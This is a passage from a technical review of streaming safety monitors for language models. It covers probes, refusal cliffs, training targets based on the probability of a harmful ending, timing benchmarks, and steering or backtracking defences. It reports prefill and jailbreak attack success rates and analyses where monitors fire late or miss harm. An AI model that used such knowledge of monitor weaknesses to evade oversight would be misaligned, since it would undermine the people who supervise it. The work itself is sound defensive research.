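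Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the likelihood method, but one outcome per request can't show whether the request was near even odds or already settled. Estimating those odds from 50 rollouts per request, sampled at a temperature above zero, would take only 3,500 rollouts for the 70 requests. The search for the best direction also included the first few generated tokens, where the model may already have begun to refuse, so the direction needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the response as well as the request.

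Kwon also edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B while it was responding to the original prefill. One edit added the direction that the harm probe uses. The other added the average difference between the model's states when it refuses and when it complies after the prefill.

| What the edit added | Where | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | First half of the response | 42% |
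| Harm direction | Whole response | 41% |
| Harm direction | Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Harm direction | Onset only | 9% |
| Refusing state | First half | 74% |
| Refusing state | Whole response | 78% |
| Refusing state | Onset only | 13% |

The "response" here is the forced opening plus 18 generated tokens, so the first half covers the opening and about seven more tokens. For the harm direction, the edit had to include the opening to have much effect. When Kwon edited only the generated tokens, at most 3% of responses were refusals. The 42% therefore shows that changing how the model represents the opening changes what follows. It doesn't show that the model was not yet committed seven tokens after the opening.

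Part of the harm direction's effect comes from general disturbance to the model. In a closely related run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14%. Random edits matched in size to the refusing state restored none. Kwon estimated the refusing state from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, so the 74% doesn't come from testing on the requests used for the estimate. The same edit raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

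These edits show that the early states influence the outcome, but not that the same states track q in unedited responses. To test that, one would measure how far ordinary prefixes lie along the refusing direction, fit q to those measurements, and run the histogram test.

In another experiment, Kwon stopped the early generated tokens from attending to the forced opening, using a base model as a control. In the safety-trained model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the corresponding base model, which has no safety training, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. The opening's influence on the response thus comes mostly from the general tendency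 to continue a text consistently, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that base models keep refusing when given the start of a refusal. A coordinate built only from safety-related features would probably miss much of what determines q.

Kwon, the study's only author, ran the full set of editing experiments on just two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and counted refusals by matching phrases. The effects may shrink in larger models and under ordinary sampling. The safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model still refused 24% of requests after the prefill, and cutting attention to the prefill didn't clearly restore more refusals. At a temperature of 0.7, the harm direction's effect on the smallest model fell from 50% to 21%.

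### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (October 2025) found that a probe's refusal score stayed high until it collapsed just before the answer. The probe's training makes this pattern difficult to interpret. Its 256 training examples were all either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary answers to harmless ones, so the probe could reach its accuracy of over 95% by detecting a harmful subject, without learning whether the model will refuse. The score may therefore have stayed high only because the model still represented the request as harmful, which Kwon's models also did when they complied. Training the probe on harmful requests that the model refused and others that it answered would separate the two explanations.

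The cliff also falls at the fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning. Whether the sequence starts at that point may be uncertain, but once it starts, each following token is nearly certain, so q barely changes. Any large fall in the score over those tokens must come from a change in what the probe reads.

The researchers partly controlled for position by testing the same closing tokens after harmless requests. No cliff appeared, but scores there were presumably already low and had little room to fall. Models with good safety scores provide better evidence, because their refusal scores stayed high through the closing tokens or even rose. The cliff therefore distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, but this doesn't show that it marks the point of commitment.

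An intervention provides some causal evidence for the score. The researchers switched off the attention heads that lowered the refusal score most at the cliff. Removing 3% of the heads brought the share of successful attacks below 10%.

They also used the size of the cliff to choose safety-training examples. Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from about 32% to between 3 and 5% for two models, compared with 1 to 2.5% when they used all the examples. The main comparison doesn't include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much selecting by cliff size contributed.

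### An answer score that changes with the format

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (May 2026) tracks a score that requires no probe. Qwen3-4B filled in a short template, for example to decide whether a sum was even, and ended with a verdict of yes or no. After each token, the researchers computed

δ = ln P(the model writes the "yes" verdict next) − ln P(it writes the "no" verdict next).

A δ of 2 means the model gives "yes" 88% of the combined probability. The study counts the model as committed once δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and doesn't change sign afterwards. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task and wording, but only 4 to 14 tokens before it in a rerun with stricter templates.

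The score δ differs from q because computing it involves skipping the rest of the template and asking for a verdict immediately. The study also used greedy decoding, under which q is 0 or 1 from the start. Sampling at a higher temperature would allow δ and q to be compared.

Even so, one of its experiments tests how well δ forecasts the verdict. A rule stopped at the first token where δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. If δ gave accurate probabilities for the final verdict, the rule would be right at least 88% of the time. In the three versions of the even-or-odd task, it was right 51 to 52% of the time, no better than chance. It usually stopped almost immediately, before the model had worked out the sum. On a task that compared two sums, it was right 95% of the time.

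Rules tuned on other responses in the same format did much better on the stricter templates, scoring 90 to 100%. But each rule also required the model to have written a minimum share of the text before the verdict, ranging from 35 to 75%, so part of their success came from position in the text.

A linear readout of the hidden states, trained and tested on the same version of the task, had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with δ. When the researchers trained the readout on other versions and tested it on a reworded template, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Training on all the versions together restored it to about 0.95. The hidden states contain information about δ in each version, but the direction that carries it changes between versions. A probe for harmful commitment could fail in the same way, so its test set should include kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data.

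This study has the most thorough position control of the three. The researchers trained a small network to split the hidden state into one part for the answer and another for progress through the template. In their main setting, the answer part had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.94 with δ. The progress part still had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.72, which suggests that a probe could seem to work fairly well by tracking position alone.

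The researchers could predict δ from the hidden state but had little control over it. When they pushed the hidden state along the direction that predicted δ, the strongest push moved δ by 0.12 on average, compared with its typical distance from zero of 2.6. None of the final verdicts changed.

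## Do monitors notice before the point of no return?

Streaming monitors often catch harmful responses within the first sentence or two, but no published study appears to have measured whether those responses could still have ended harmlessly at that point. This is hard to measure partly because developers train most monitors to find harm that is already in the text.

### Three training targets

The meaning of a monitor's score depends on its training labels, which developers have assigned by asking three different questions. Here are the answers for a version of the letter to Sam with a polite closing line added.

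| Latest words of the response | Are these words harmful? | Has the response become harmful yet? | How likely is a harmful ending (q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | no | no | 0.55 |
| "here is the letter." | no | no | 0.96 |
| "Dear Sam, I hope the new job is going well." | no | no | 0.97 |
| "If you mention the audit to anyone," and a threat | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| "Best wishes," | no | yes | 1.00 |

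Only the last column gives the committor. Training on either of the first two columns counts an alarm at "here is the letter." as a mistake, even though the response has already passed the 0.95 level.

Copying the finished response's label onto every prefix approximates the last column with little computation. If one model wrote all the training responses and they appear in their natural proportions, the average label at a prefix is q. But safety datasets usually contain a much larger share of harmful responses than a model would produce by itself. In the tree for the letter to Sam, q is 0.10 at the prompt, 0.05 after "I" and 0.55 after "Sure,". If a developer balances the training set so that half the responses are harmful, the odds of harm rise ninefold at every prefix, and the average label becomes 0.32 after "I" and 0.92 after "Sure,". Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) similarly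 object in *Predict, Don't React* that copied labels mark ordinary openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, object for a different reason. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one share an opening. Copied labels push the monitor's score towards 0.5 throughout that opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. That score is an error for a monitor that looks for harmful text, but it would be correct for one that estimates q if the two continuations were equally likely.

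### Monitors that look for harmful text

The Streaming Content Monitor answers the first question. Li, Sheng and colleagues (*From Judgment to Interference*, 2025) built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses to train it. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or not, and a simple rule marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words. In the threat to Sam, "audit" would be marked as harmful. The rule is crude, but the researchers found it worked better than asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words or comparing the token probabilities of an uncensored model with those of a safety-trained one.

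The training also uses the label of the whole response and penalises the monitor for scoring a response as harmful when none of its tokens scores high. This gives the token scores some information about the outcome. But words before the first harmful sentence are still labelled harmless, no matter how likely a harmful ending is by then.

The monitor stops a response once it has classified k tokens as harmful, wherever they occur. The researchers chose k from 1 to 10 using validation data. Raising k increased precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. The monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, detection took 18% of the tokens, or about 75 words of a typical harmful response in the dataset,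 where the average length is about 416 words.

In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses, without labels for partial text, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 36.8% when it read them as growing prefixes. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size wrongly flagged 2.3%.

Qwen3Guard-Stream addresses the second question, although its developers also come close to answering the third. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they take an unsafe response and have several language models continue it from each prefix. A prefix passes the first test if a classifier labels at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or controversial. Another model, instructed not to predict what comes next, then reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is already unsafe. The first prefix to pass both tests marks the boundary.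 Earlier tokens are labeled safe, and later tokens get the label of the whole response.

The developers added the second test because rollouts "may overestimate the risk" of harmless tokens. That makes sense for detecting onset, but the test also removes every case in which commitment comes before onset. With a q of 0.96, "here is the letter." would pass the first test, fail the second and be labeled safe in the training set.

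### Probes trained on whole exchanges

Anthropic's monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a linear probe on the hidden states of the model writing the response. Cunningham and colleagues had only one label per exchange, so they needed a way to train the probe on earlier tokens without assigning that label to every token.

They made two changes to the usual training. First, they averaged the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would have less effect. In use, the probe has a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number. Second, they weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe finds it. If z_t is the averaged score at position t, y is the exchange's label and σ converts a score into a probability, the loss is

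L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u),

where BCE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the last sum runs over all positions u.

In a harmful exchange with two positions, a harmless opening might score −3 (a probability of 0.05) and a harmful passage 3 (0.95). An unweighted average gives a loss of 1.55, nearly all of it from the opening. The weights reduce the loss to 0.06, so the probe can rate the opening harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange with 100 positions, one scoring 3 and the rest −3, the weights raise the loss from 0.08 to 2.46, so a single confident false alarm brings a large penalty.

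This suits a monitor that must rarely interrupt harmless conversations, but the score is therefore not an estimate of q. A low score after "here is the letter." incurs almost no penalty as long as the score rises once the threat appears. Averaging adds a further delay. If token scores jump from −3 to 3 and stay there, a 16-token average takes nine tokens to turn positive.

The probe takes very little compute. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the deployed design, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. It uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run their earlier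 classifier on every exchange, and about one-eighth of that needed for a two-stage system without probes.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. The tests on recorded attacks counted a flag anywhere in the response as a successful defence, so they do not show how early the probe flagged the attack.

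Single alarming words can still cause errors in such probes, as He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. A biologist's ordinary conversation about a pathogen shares many terms with a request for a weapon, and a few such terms can determine the result because the weighted loss concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers instead trained the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. They also added a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows varied widely, but only for harmless exchanges, because the harmful passages in a harmful exchange may be far apart.

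At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe raised the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. If that gain is proportional, a monitor that caught 60% of harmful exchanges would now catch about 81%. The AUROC was already 97.40%, and the change removed 31% of the remaining error.

The eight windows protect less than they seem to. Each starts one token after the last, so one extreme word raises the scores of up to 16 windows, and all of the top eight may contain it. On the chemistry tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates rose from 78.9% to 81.0% with the eight-window average, and to 81.7% when the penalty was added. Repeated runs varied by one to three points. He and colleagues also report that long, harmless conversations full of technical terms still cause errors. A probe that responds to such terms measures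 the topic of the exchange, which can stay the same while q changes.

### StreamGuard, a learned committor

Kavumba and colleagues trained a monitor called StreamGuard on the third question. For a prefix s of a training response, they sample 16 continuations, have a judge score each completed response, and use the average as the target:

v(s) = (1/16) Σ judge(s + continuation).

This is the rollout estimate of q. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 each generate four rollouts at temperature 0.7. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model judges the complete responses. At the last token, the target is the response's label.

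With 16 rollouts, the standard error of a target can be as large as 0.125. Much of this noise cancels out in training, because the monitor's loss is lowest when its score equals the average target for prefixes it can't tell apart. The monitor is a language model, with up to 8 billion parameters in the main tests. It needs only the text of the conversation, so developers can use it with any model.

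StreamGuard raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5 for two tokens in a row. If the score matched q exactly, the alarm would come just after the response became more likely than not to end in harm, and often well before the point of no return.

The timing test used 813 unsafe responses from Qwen3Guard's public test set, in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm was on time if it came before the end of that sentence. StreamGuard caught 92.6% of the responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size and in its stricter setting, caught 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of harmless responses in a separate test.

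StreamGuard's advantage comes from missing fewer responses. Among the responses that each monitor caught, StreamGuard was on time for 97.4% and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 97.6%. Training on future risk therefore improved detection, but this test doesn't show that it made alarms earlier. StreamGuard may still have reacted a few tokens sooner within the marked sentence, but the test could not detect that difference.

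### What the ablations show

Kavumba and colleagues also retrained StreamGuard with different targets. In the first three rows below, the rollouts come from all four models.

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the rollout scores | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest rollout score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest rollout score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
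| Average, Llama 3 8B rollouts only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B rollouts only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The second and third rows roughly correspond to different alarm levels for q. Suppose each rollout scores 0 or 1 and the four models behave alike. The highest of 16 scores is then 1 unless every rollout is safe, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶, which passes 0.5 when q is about 0.04. The lowest score is 1 only if every rollout is harmful, so its expected value is q¹⁶, which passes 0.5 when q is about 0.96. Training on the lowest score should therefore produce a monitor that raises the alarm only when the response is almost certain to end in harm.

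That version was still on time for 82.5% of the responses, so a monitor designed to react only at about the point of no return can pass this test most of the time. This is because an alarm counts as on time if it comes before the sentence ends, even if harmful words have already appeared. The judge reads the prefix along with each continuation, so once those words have appeared, nearly every rollout counts as harmful.

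The last two rows show how much the target depends on the model that writes the rollouts. Changing that model from Llama 3 8B to Qwen2.5 7B reduced on-time alarms by eight points on the same test responses. Qwen2.5's continuations may have turned safe more often, which would lower the targets.

StreamGuard's score therefore estimates q for a pool of models. If four models have q values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 after the same prefix, the target is 0.65, which is wrong for all of them. It may also be wrong for the model StreamGuard is monitoring, which could recover from bad openings more or less often than the pool. The histogram test and the others described earlier would show how well the score tracks q for a particular model. The benchmark introduced with *Kelp* (2025), another streaming monitor, supports monitors built for particular models, but it labels whole responses rather than the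 risk at each prefix.

Denser labels made little difference. A version that used targets at only about every eighth token was on time for 93.1% of responses, with 4.6% false alarms. A developer who wanted targets from the monitored model itself could therefore skip most of the rollouts needed to label every token.

Predicting the continuation can also prevent false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step to a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the monitor flags a token, a second model predicts in outline how the response will continue and reasons about whether it is safe. The system stops the response only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe. On sensitive but harmless requests to GPT-4o, the average over-refusal rate was 7.2%, compared with 28.4% for the original monitor and 28.7% for the new system without the second step. Many of the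 original alarms therefore came at prefixes that looked dangerous but led to harmless responses. The study measures total running time but doesn't compare the position of the alarm with onset or q. The response also continues while the second model reasons, so the stop can come later than the first alarm.

### What timing benchmarks measure

Many evaluations ignore timing. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming monitors by counting a response as flagged if the monitor fires at any point, so an alarm at the last token scores the same as one at the first.

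Other studies report the percentage of a response that a monitor reads before raising an alarm, which depends heavily on the response's length. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each sentence before the user sees it. On average, it needed 26.7% of an unsafe response on the BeaverTails benchmark and 4.7% on WildGuardTest. Judging by the average number of tokens saved, both figures correspond to an alarm after a little over 20 tokens. The percentages differ because the WildGuardTest responses are much longer.

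Counting sentences avoids this problem, but the results still depend on the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 76.5% of unsafe responses in the first sentence on Safe-RLHF, 33.8% on WildGuardTest and 25.7% on StreamSafe, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built. StreamSafe includes a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so unsafe content can take longer to appear. SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% within two sentences across five benchmarks, and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. StreamSafe's labels mark the sentence where unsafe evidence first appears, but they don't show when the response became committed.

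Training on partial responses helped SentGuard catch unsafe responses much earlier. On WildGuardTest, it caught 53.9% of them in the first sentence when trained only on complete responses, and 83.5% when trained on partial responses as well. Some of the delay in older monitors therefore came from their training rather than from a lack of evidence in the text.

The test set used for StreamGuard contains few responses in which harm begins late. In 91% of the set's responses, the marked sentence is the first one. A monitor that was on time for all of these and missed the rest would score 91%, better than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 89.9%. The remaining 9% is about 73 responses, too few to conclude much about responses that stay harmless for several paragraphs and then turn harmful.

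Early alarms can also lead to untested claims about commitment. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a monitor called ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, with a median stop 7% of the way through. The paper's explanation is that harmful answers "commit to their content in the first sentence or two". This is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the monitor could recognise those answers early. They may have been committed from the prompt onward, or a few might still have turned into refusals. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold to favour early stops over a low false-alarm rate.

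### Measuring q at the alarm

In the StreamGuard test, an alarm is on time if it comes before the first harmful sentence ends, even if q is already high. In the letter to Sam, q reaches 0.96 at "here is the letter.", but an alarm would still be on time after the greeting and most of the threat.

Without extra rollouts, a monitor's precision can estimate the average q at the alarm if the monitor records its alarms but lets every response finish. Each flagged response is then a single rollout from the prefix where the alarm came, and precision is the share of these responses that end in harm.

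Early alarms conflict with high precision. If q is below 0.95 every time a monitor fires, more than 5% of the responses it flags would have ended safely. For the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, 97.1% of flagged responses were harmful. If the test set had been one model's ordinary output, the average q at its alarms would have been 0.97. This estimate is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues collected responses from several sources and deliberately added harmful ones.

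Like a calibration curve, precision can't show how q varies between alarms. If a monitor has 60% precision, every alarm might come when q is 0.6, or 60% of its alarms might come at harmful text and the rest at harmless technical terms. Researchers would need to sample repeatedly from the point of each alarm to distinguish these cases.

1. Sample responses from the monitored model under its normal settings, using a realistic mix of prompts. Let the monitor record alarms without stopping anything.
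2. Sample 100 rollouts from the prefix at each first alarm, again without stopping any. This gives q at that alarm.
3. For responses that ended in harm, including those the monitor missed, measure q at enough other prefixes to find the point of no return. Have people mark where the harm begins.
4. Report how many tokens the alarm came before or after each of these two places, along with the false-alarm rate. Report responses whose harm begins after the first sentence separately.

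The second step would take 100,000 rollouts for 1,000 alarms, or about 50 million tokens if each rollout averages 500. Merrill and Srivastava generated about 1,800 times as many for their study of deception. The sample should include alarms on responses that ended safely, because keeping only the harmful responses would over-represent prefixes with a high q and make the monitor's alarms seem later than they are.

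The closest existing evidence is the SingProbe team's experiment, described earlier, in which a probe picked out prefixes that had a raised risk but still usually led to safe endings. However, the team chose those prefixes because they came before any unsafe text, so the result doesn't show what q is when a deployed monitor raises its first alarm.

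## When should a system step in, and what can it still change?

Even after a model passes its point of no return, the system around it can end the response at any token. Stopping works as well at q = 0.96 as at q = 0.10, because it doesn't depend on what the model would have written next. If a monitor cuts off the letter to Sam after "here is the letter.", the threat never appears.

Stopping a completion can't undo what the user has already read, so the system has its own point of no return, the moment when harmful text reaches the user. In the letter to Sam, that moment comes after the model's point of no return. A provider can delay the system's point further by waiting to display the newest words.

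### The price of a safe ending

A stop discards the rest of the response, including anything useful. A gentler system would let the model continue and change its token probabilities only as much as it takes to rule out a harmful ending. Given q at every prefix, it would draw the next token v with probability

p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · [1 − q(s + v)] / [1 − q(s)].

This is the ideal proposal from importance sampling, with the chance of a safe ending in place of q. The new probabilities add up to 1 because of the one-step equation. In the letter to Sam, the probability of "Sure," drops from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.45/0.90 = 0.05, and the probability that "here is the letter." follows it drops from 0.50 to about 0.04. Mathematicians call this kind of reweighting a Doob h-transform. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula for language models whose output must follow a grammar, with "valid"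 in place of "safe".

To find the cost, multiply the new probabilities along a whole response. The chances of a safe ending at the intermediate prefixes cancel. Each safe response becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely as before, where q is the value at the prefix where steering began, and each harmful response gets probability zero. The logarithm of the new probability over the old one is then the same for every response the steered model can write. Its average is the KL divergence from the original model:

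KL(p* ‖ p) = −ln(1 − q).

Among policies that always end safely, p* has the smallest KL divergence from p. For any such policy r, KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ p*) − ln(1 − q), and the first term on the right is never negative.

Sampling complete continuations and keeping the first one that the judge labels safe gives exactly the same distribution of responses and doesn't require knowing q. This takes 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of the average number of attempts.

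| q where steering begins | KL cost | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

The minimum change needed to prevent a harmful ending, measured as KL divergence from the model's original distribution, grows smoothly as the probability of harm, q, rises. A point of no return set at 0.95 or 0.99 therefore doesn't mark a sudden jump in difficulty. Each tenfold drop in the chance of a safe ending adds 2.3 nats to the change required. Accepting some risk doesn't reduce it much. From q = 0.99, cutting the chance of harm to 10% takes at least 3.8 nats, compared with 4.6 for cutting it to zero.

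The size of the intervention needed becomes infinite only at q = 1, for example after a harmful sentence that the judge will count regardless of what follows. A sampling rule such as top-p can make it infinite earlier by removing every safe continuation, but relaxing the rule restores them.

Chemists have a matching result for molecules, where the aim is usually to make a rare reaction happen. *Splitting probabilities as optimal controllers of rare reactive events* (Singh and Limmer, 2024) simulates molecules with an added force that follows the gradient of the logarithm of the committor. The driven molecule reacts reliably, and in the same ways as it would without the force. The KL divergence between driven and natural paths must be at least minus the logarithm of the natural reaction probability, and the committor force achieves exactly this minimum.

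When a reaction must finish by a deadline, its committor has to depend on the time remaining. The ordinary committor can approximate this time-dependent one only if the molecule settles within each stable state much faster than it crosses between them. Text doesn't need this approximation, because the length of the prefix already shows how much room is left.

### Steering with an estimate of q

In practice, a system can only estimate q. *LatticeBridge* (2026), which steers sequence models towards outputs that satisfy strict constraints, notes that the exact calculation would have to run backwards over the model's continuous hidden states, which is not tractable in its implementation.

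When q is estimated, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Suppose a monitor that looks for harmful text estimates q at 0.50 instead of 0.96 for "here is the letter." but its estimate for "but I'll keep it polite." is correct. If it steers only the step after "Sure," it will choose "here is the letter." 37% of the time instead of 4%. The chance of a harmful ending is then 44%, compared with 18% if the exact q were used at that step and 55% with no steering.

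Errors matter most near q = 1. If the true value after a token is 0.99, an estimate of 0.98 doubles that token's weight. An estimate of exactly 1 rules the token out, even if a safe ending is still possible.

A simpler system would block only the tokens that make harm certain. According to *Attention Meets Reachability*, blocking matches the ideal reweighting only when all the remaining tokens leave the same chance of success. Otherwise, the KL divergence between the two at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest. After "Sure," neither continuation makes harm certain, so the blocking system would do nothing. The chances of a safe ending are 0.86 and 0.04, so the limit is 3.1, and the actual divergence is 0.89.

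### When an intervention stops mattering

An intervention that has a downside at every token should stop once it no longer helps. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured when an intervention stops helping in a masked diffusion language model, which gradually fills in hidden positions. They used classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's token scores with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The study measured whether the text met a requirement, such as containing certain keywords, so it doesn't test safety.

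A half-finished text has two committors. The guided committor is its probability of success if guidance stays on, and the base committor is its probability of success if guidance is switched off immediately. The guided committor minus the base committor is the remaining value of guidance. The "commitment horizon" is the earliest step at which guidance can be switched off, then or at any later step, without lowering the success rate by more than a stated tolerance.

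The experiment covered 200 prompts on each of 13 tasks. On the twelve tasks with a median horizon, it came 16 to 42% of the way through generation. In three groups of tasks, 55 to 78% of the positions were still hidden at that point. Switching guidance off at each prompt's own horizon lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. But this figure includes prompts with no horizon in the tested range, for which guidance stayed on. These made up 4 to 49% of the prompts on the twelve tasks and all of the prompts on the thirteenth.

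The same definition works for harm. The value of an intervention at a given prefix is q, the probability of a harmful ending, without the intervention minus q with it. The horizon is the earliest token such that switching the intervention off there, or at any later token, raises the rate of harmful endings by at most, say, one percentage point. To find the horizon, researchers would run the intervention for the first t tokens, let the model finish without it, and repeat this for several values of t.

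J-Anchor, the defence introduced earlier that restores a model's refusal signal by adjusting its hidden states, provides one such measurement. With 500 forced tokens on Qwen3.5-4B, Yang and colleagues found no successful attacks on StrongREJECT when J-Anchor ran throughout. When it ran only over the forced tokens, 18.2% succeeded. With a tolerance of one point, the horizon on this test therefore lies beyond the 500th token. (The state here has to include the adjusted hidden states as well as the text.)

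A value of zero can mean either that the response is already safe or that the intervention can no longer make it safe. A study should therefore report q alongside the horizon.

The diffusion study also shows where steering has the most effect. In terms of harm, one step of the ideal reweighting lowers the expected q by the variance of q over the next tokens, divided by 1 − q. In the letter to Sam, the reduction is 0.0225/0.90 = 0.025 at the prompt and 0.168/0.45 = 0.37 after "Sure," about fifteen times as much. If every possible next token leaves q the same, steering can't lower it at that step but may at a later one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the remaining value of guidance is the expected sum of its gains over the remaining steps, so one step without a gain doesn't mark the horizon.

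### Stopping, redirecting and backtracking

A system can stop the response, redirect it from its current point, or backtrack by deleting some text and sampling again. Backtracking changes the prefix, so it can help even when q has reached 1.

*SafeSpec* gives the chance of finding at least one safe candidate in K tries as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that a single try is safe. Here is the result for the letter to Sam, assuming each try is a complete response and the judge is always right.

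| Where sampling resumes | q | Safe within 1 try | Safe within 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "here is the letter." | 0.96 | 4% | 18% |
| After "Sure," | 0.55 | 45% | 95% |
| At the prompt | 0.10 | 90% | 99.999% |

Going back one phrase helps more than four extra tries.

**Resetting the whole response.** In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when their response has become unsafe. The system then shows the user only what follows the reset. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer.

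Training with resets produced fewer unsafe responses under greedy decoding than similar training without them. The share fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for a Llama 3 8B model and from 10.8% to 6.1% for a Gemma 2 2B model. A prefilled opening succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time against the one trained with resets. AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt, still succeeded 37% of the time.

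The Llama model reset on about half of the test prompts, but the version without resets was unsafe on only 5.2% of them, so most of the resets were probably unnecessary. On these prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and reduced useful output per second by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

**Deleting only the last part.** *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give a command that deletes a chosen number of preceding tokens. A small buffer holds back the output so that these tokens can be removed before the user sees them. Across five models, the attack success rate on harmful queries fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed.

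When the researchers prevented one trained model from backtracking, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% before any of this training. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting harmful text rather than writing less of it. When they prevented backtracking only in the middle of responses, the rate was 7%.

**Using an outside monitor.** *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guard model and does not require training the language model. The system hides the newest 40 tokens, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds a problem, the system deletes the hidden tokens and tries again, up to five times.

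With Qwen2.5 7B on BeaverTails, 12.28% of responses were harmful without intervention, and 10.06% were harmful with deletion and ordinary resampling. The rate fell to 4.53% when the model instead began the new text with a criticism of its own answer. A response that the guard never flags is the same under both methods, so the guard's misses account for at most 4.53 points of the 10.06%. The guard had therefore flagged more than half of the responses that stayed harmful after resampling, but new samples from the same place were still harmful. We would expect this if q was already high 40 tokens earlier.

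With a 20-token buffer, extra tries stopped lowering the rate at about 4.5%. A longer buffer with a single retry lowered it to about 1%, with an average wait of about 120 tokens. This fits the table above, but a longer buffer also allows a longer self-criticism, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of going further back.

The diffusion model that Zhou and colleagues studied provides similar evidence. They took failed texts, hid three filled positions again, and let the guided model continue. Success rose from 23% to 39% when they chose the positions using the committor, and to 38% when they used the model's own confidence, which takes almost no computation. Having positions to rewrite mattered more than which positions they chose.

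J-Anchor redirects the completion without deleting the prefix. It switches on only if the model's hidden states show a strong enough signal of either harmfulness or refusal before the response begins.

On three models and three benchmarks, J-Anchor cut the success rate of attacks that used a short fixed opening from 54.1–89.0% to at most 3.8%. For attacks with 500 forced tokens, it cut the rate from 83.0–94.0% to at most 2.5%. On a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, up to 5.0% of the short attacks and 11.5% of the long ones still succeeded. The refusal rate for harmless XSTest requests stayed at 7.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% on Gemma 4 E4B.

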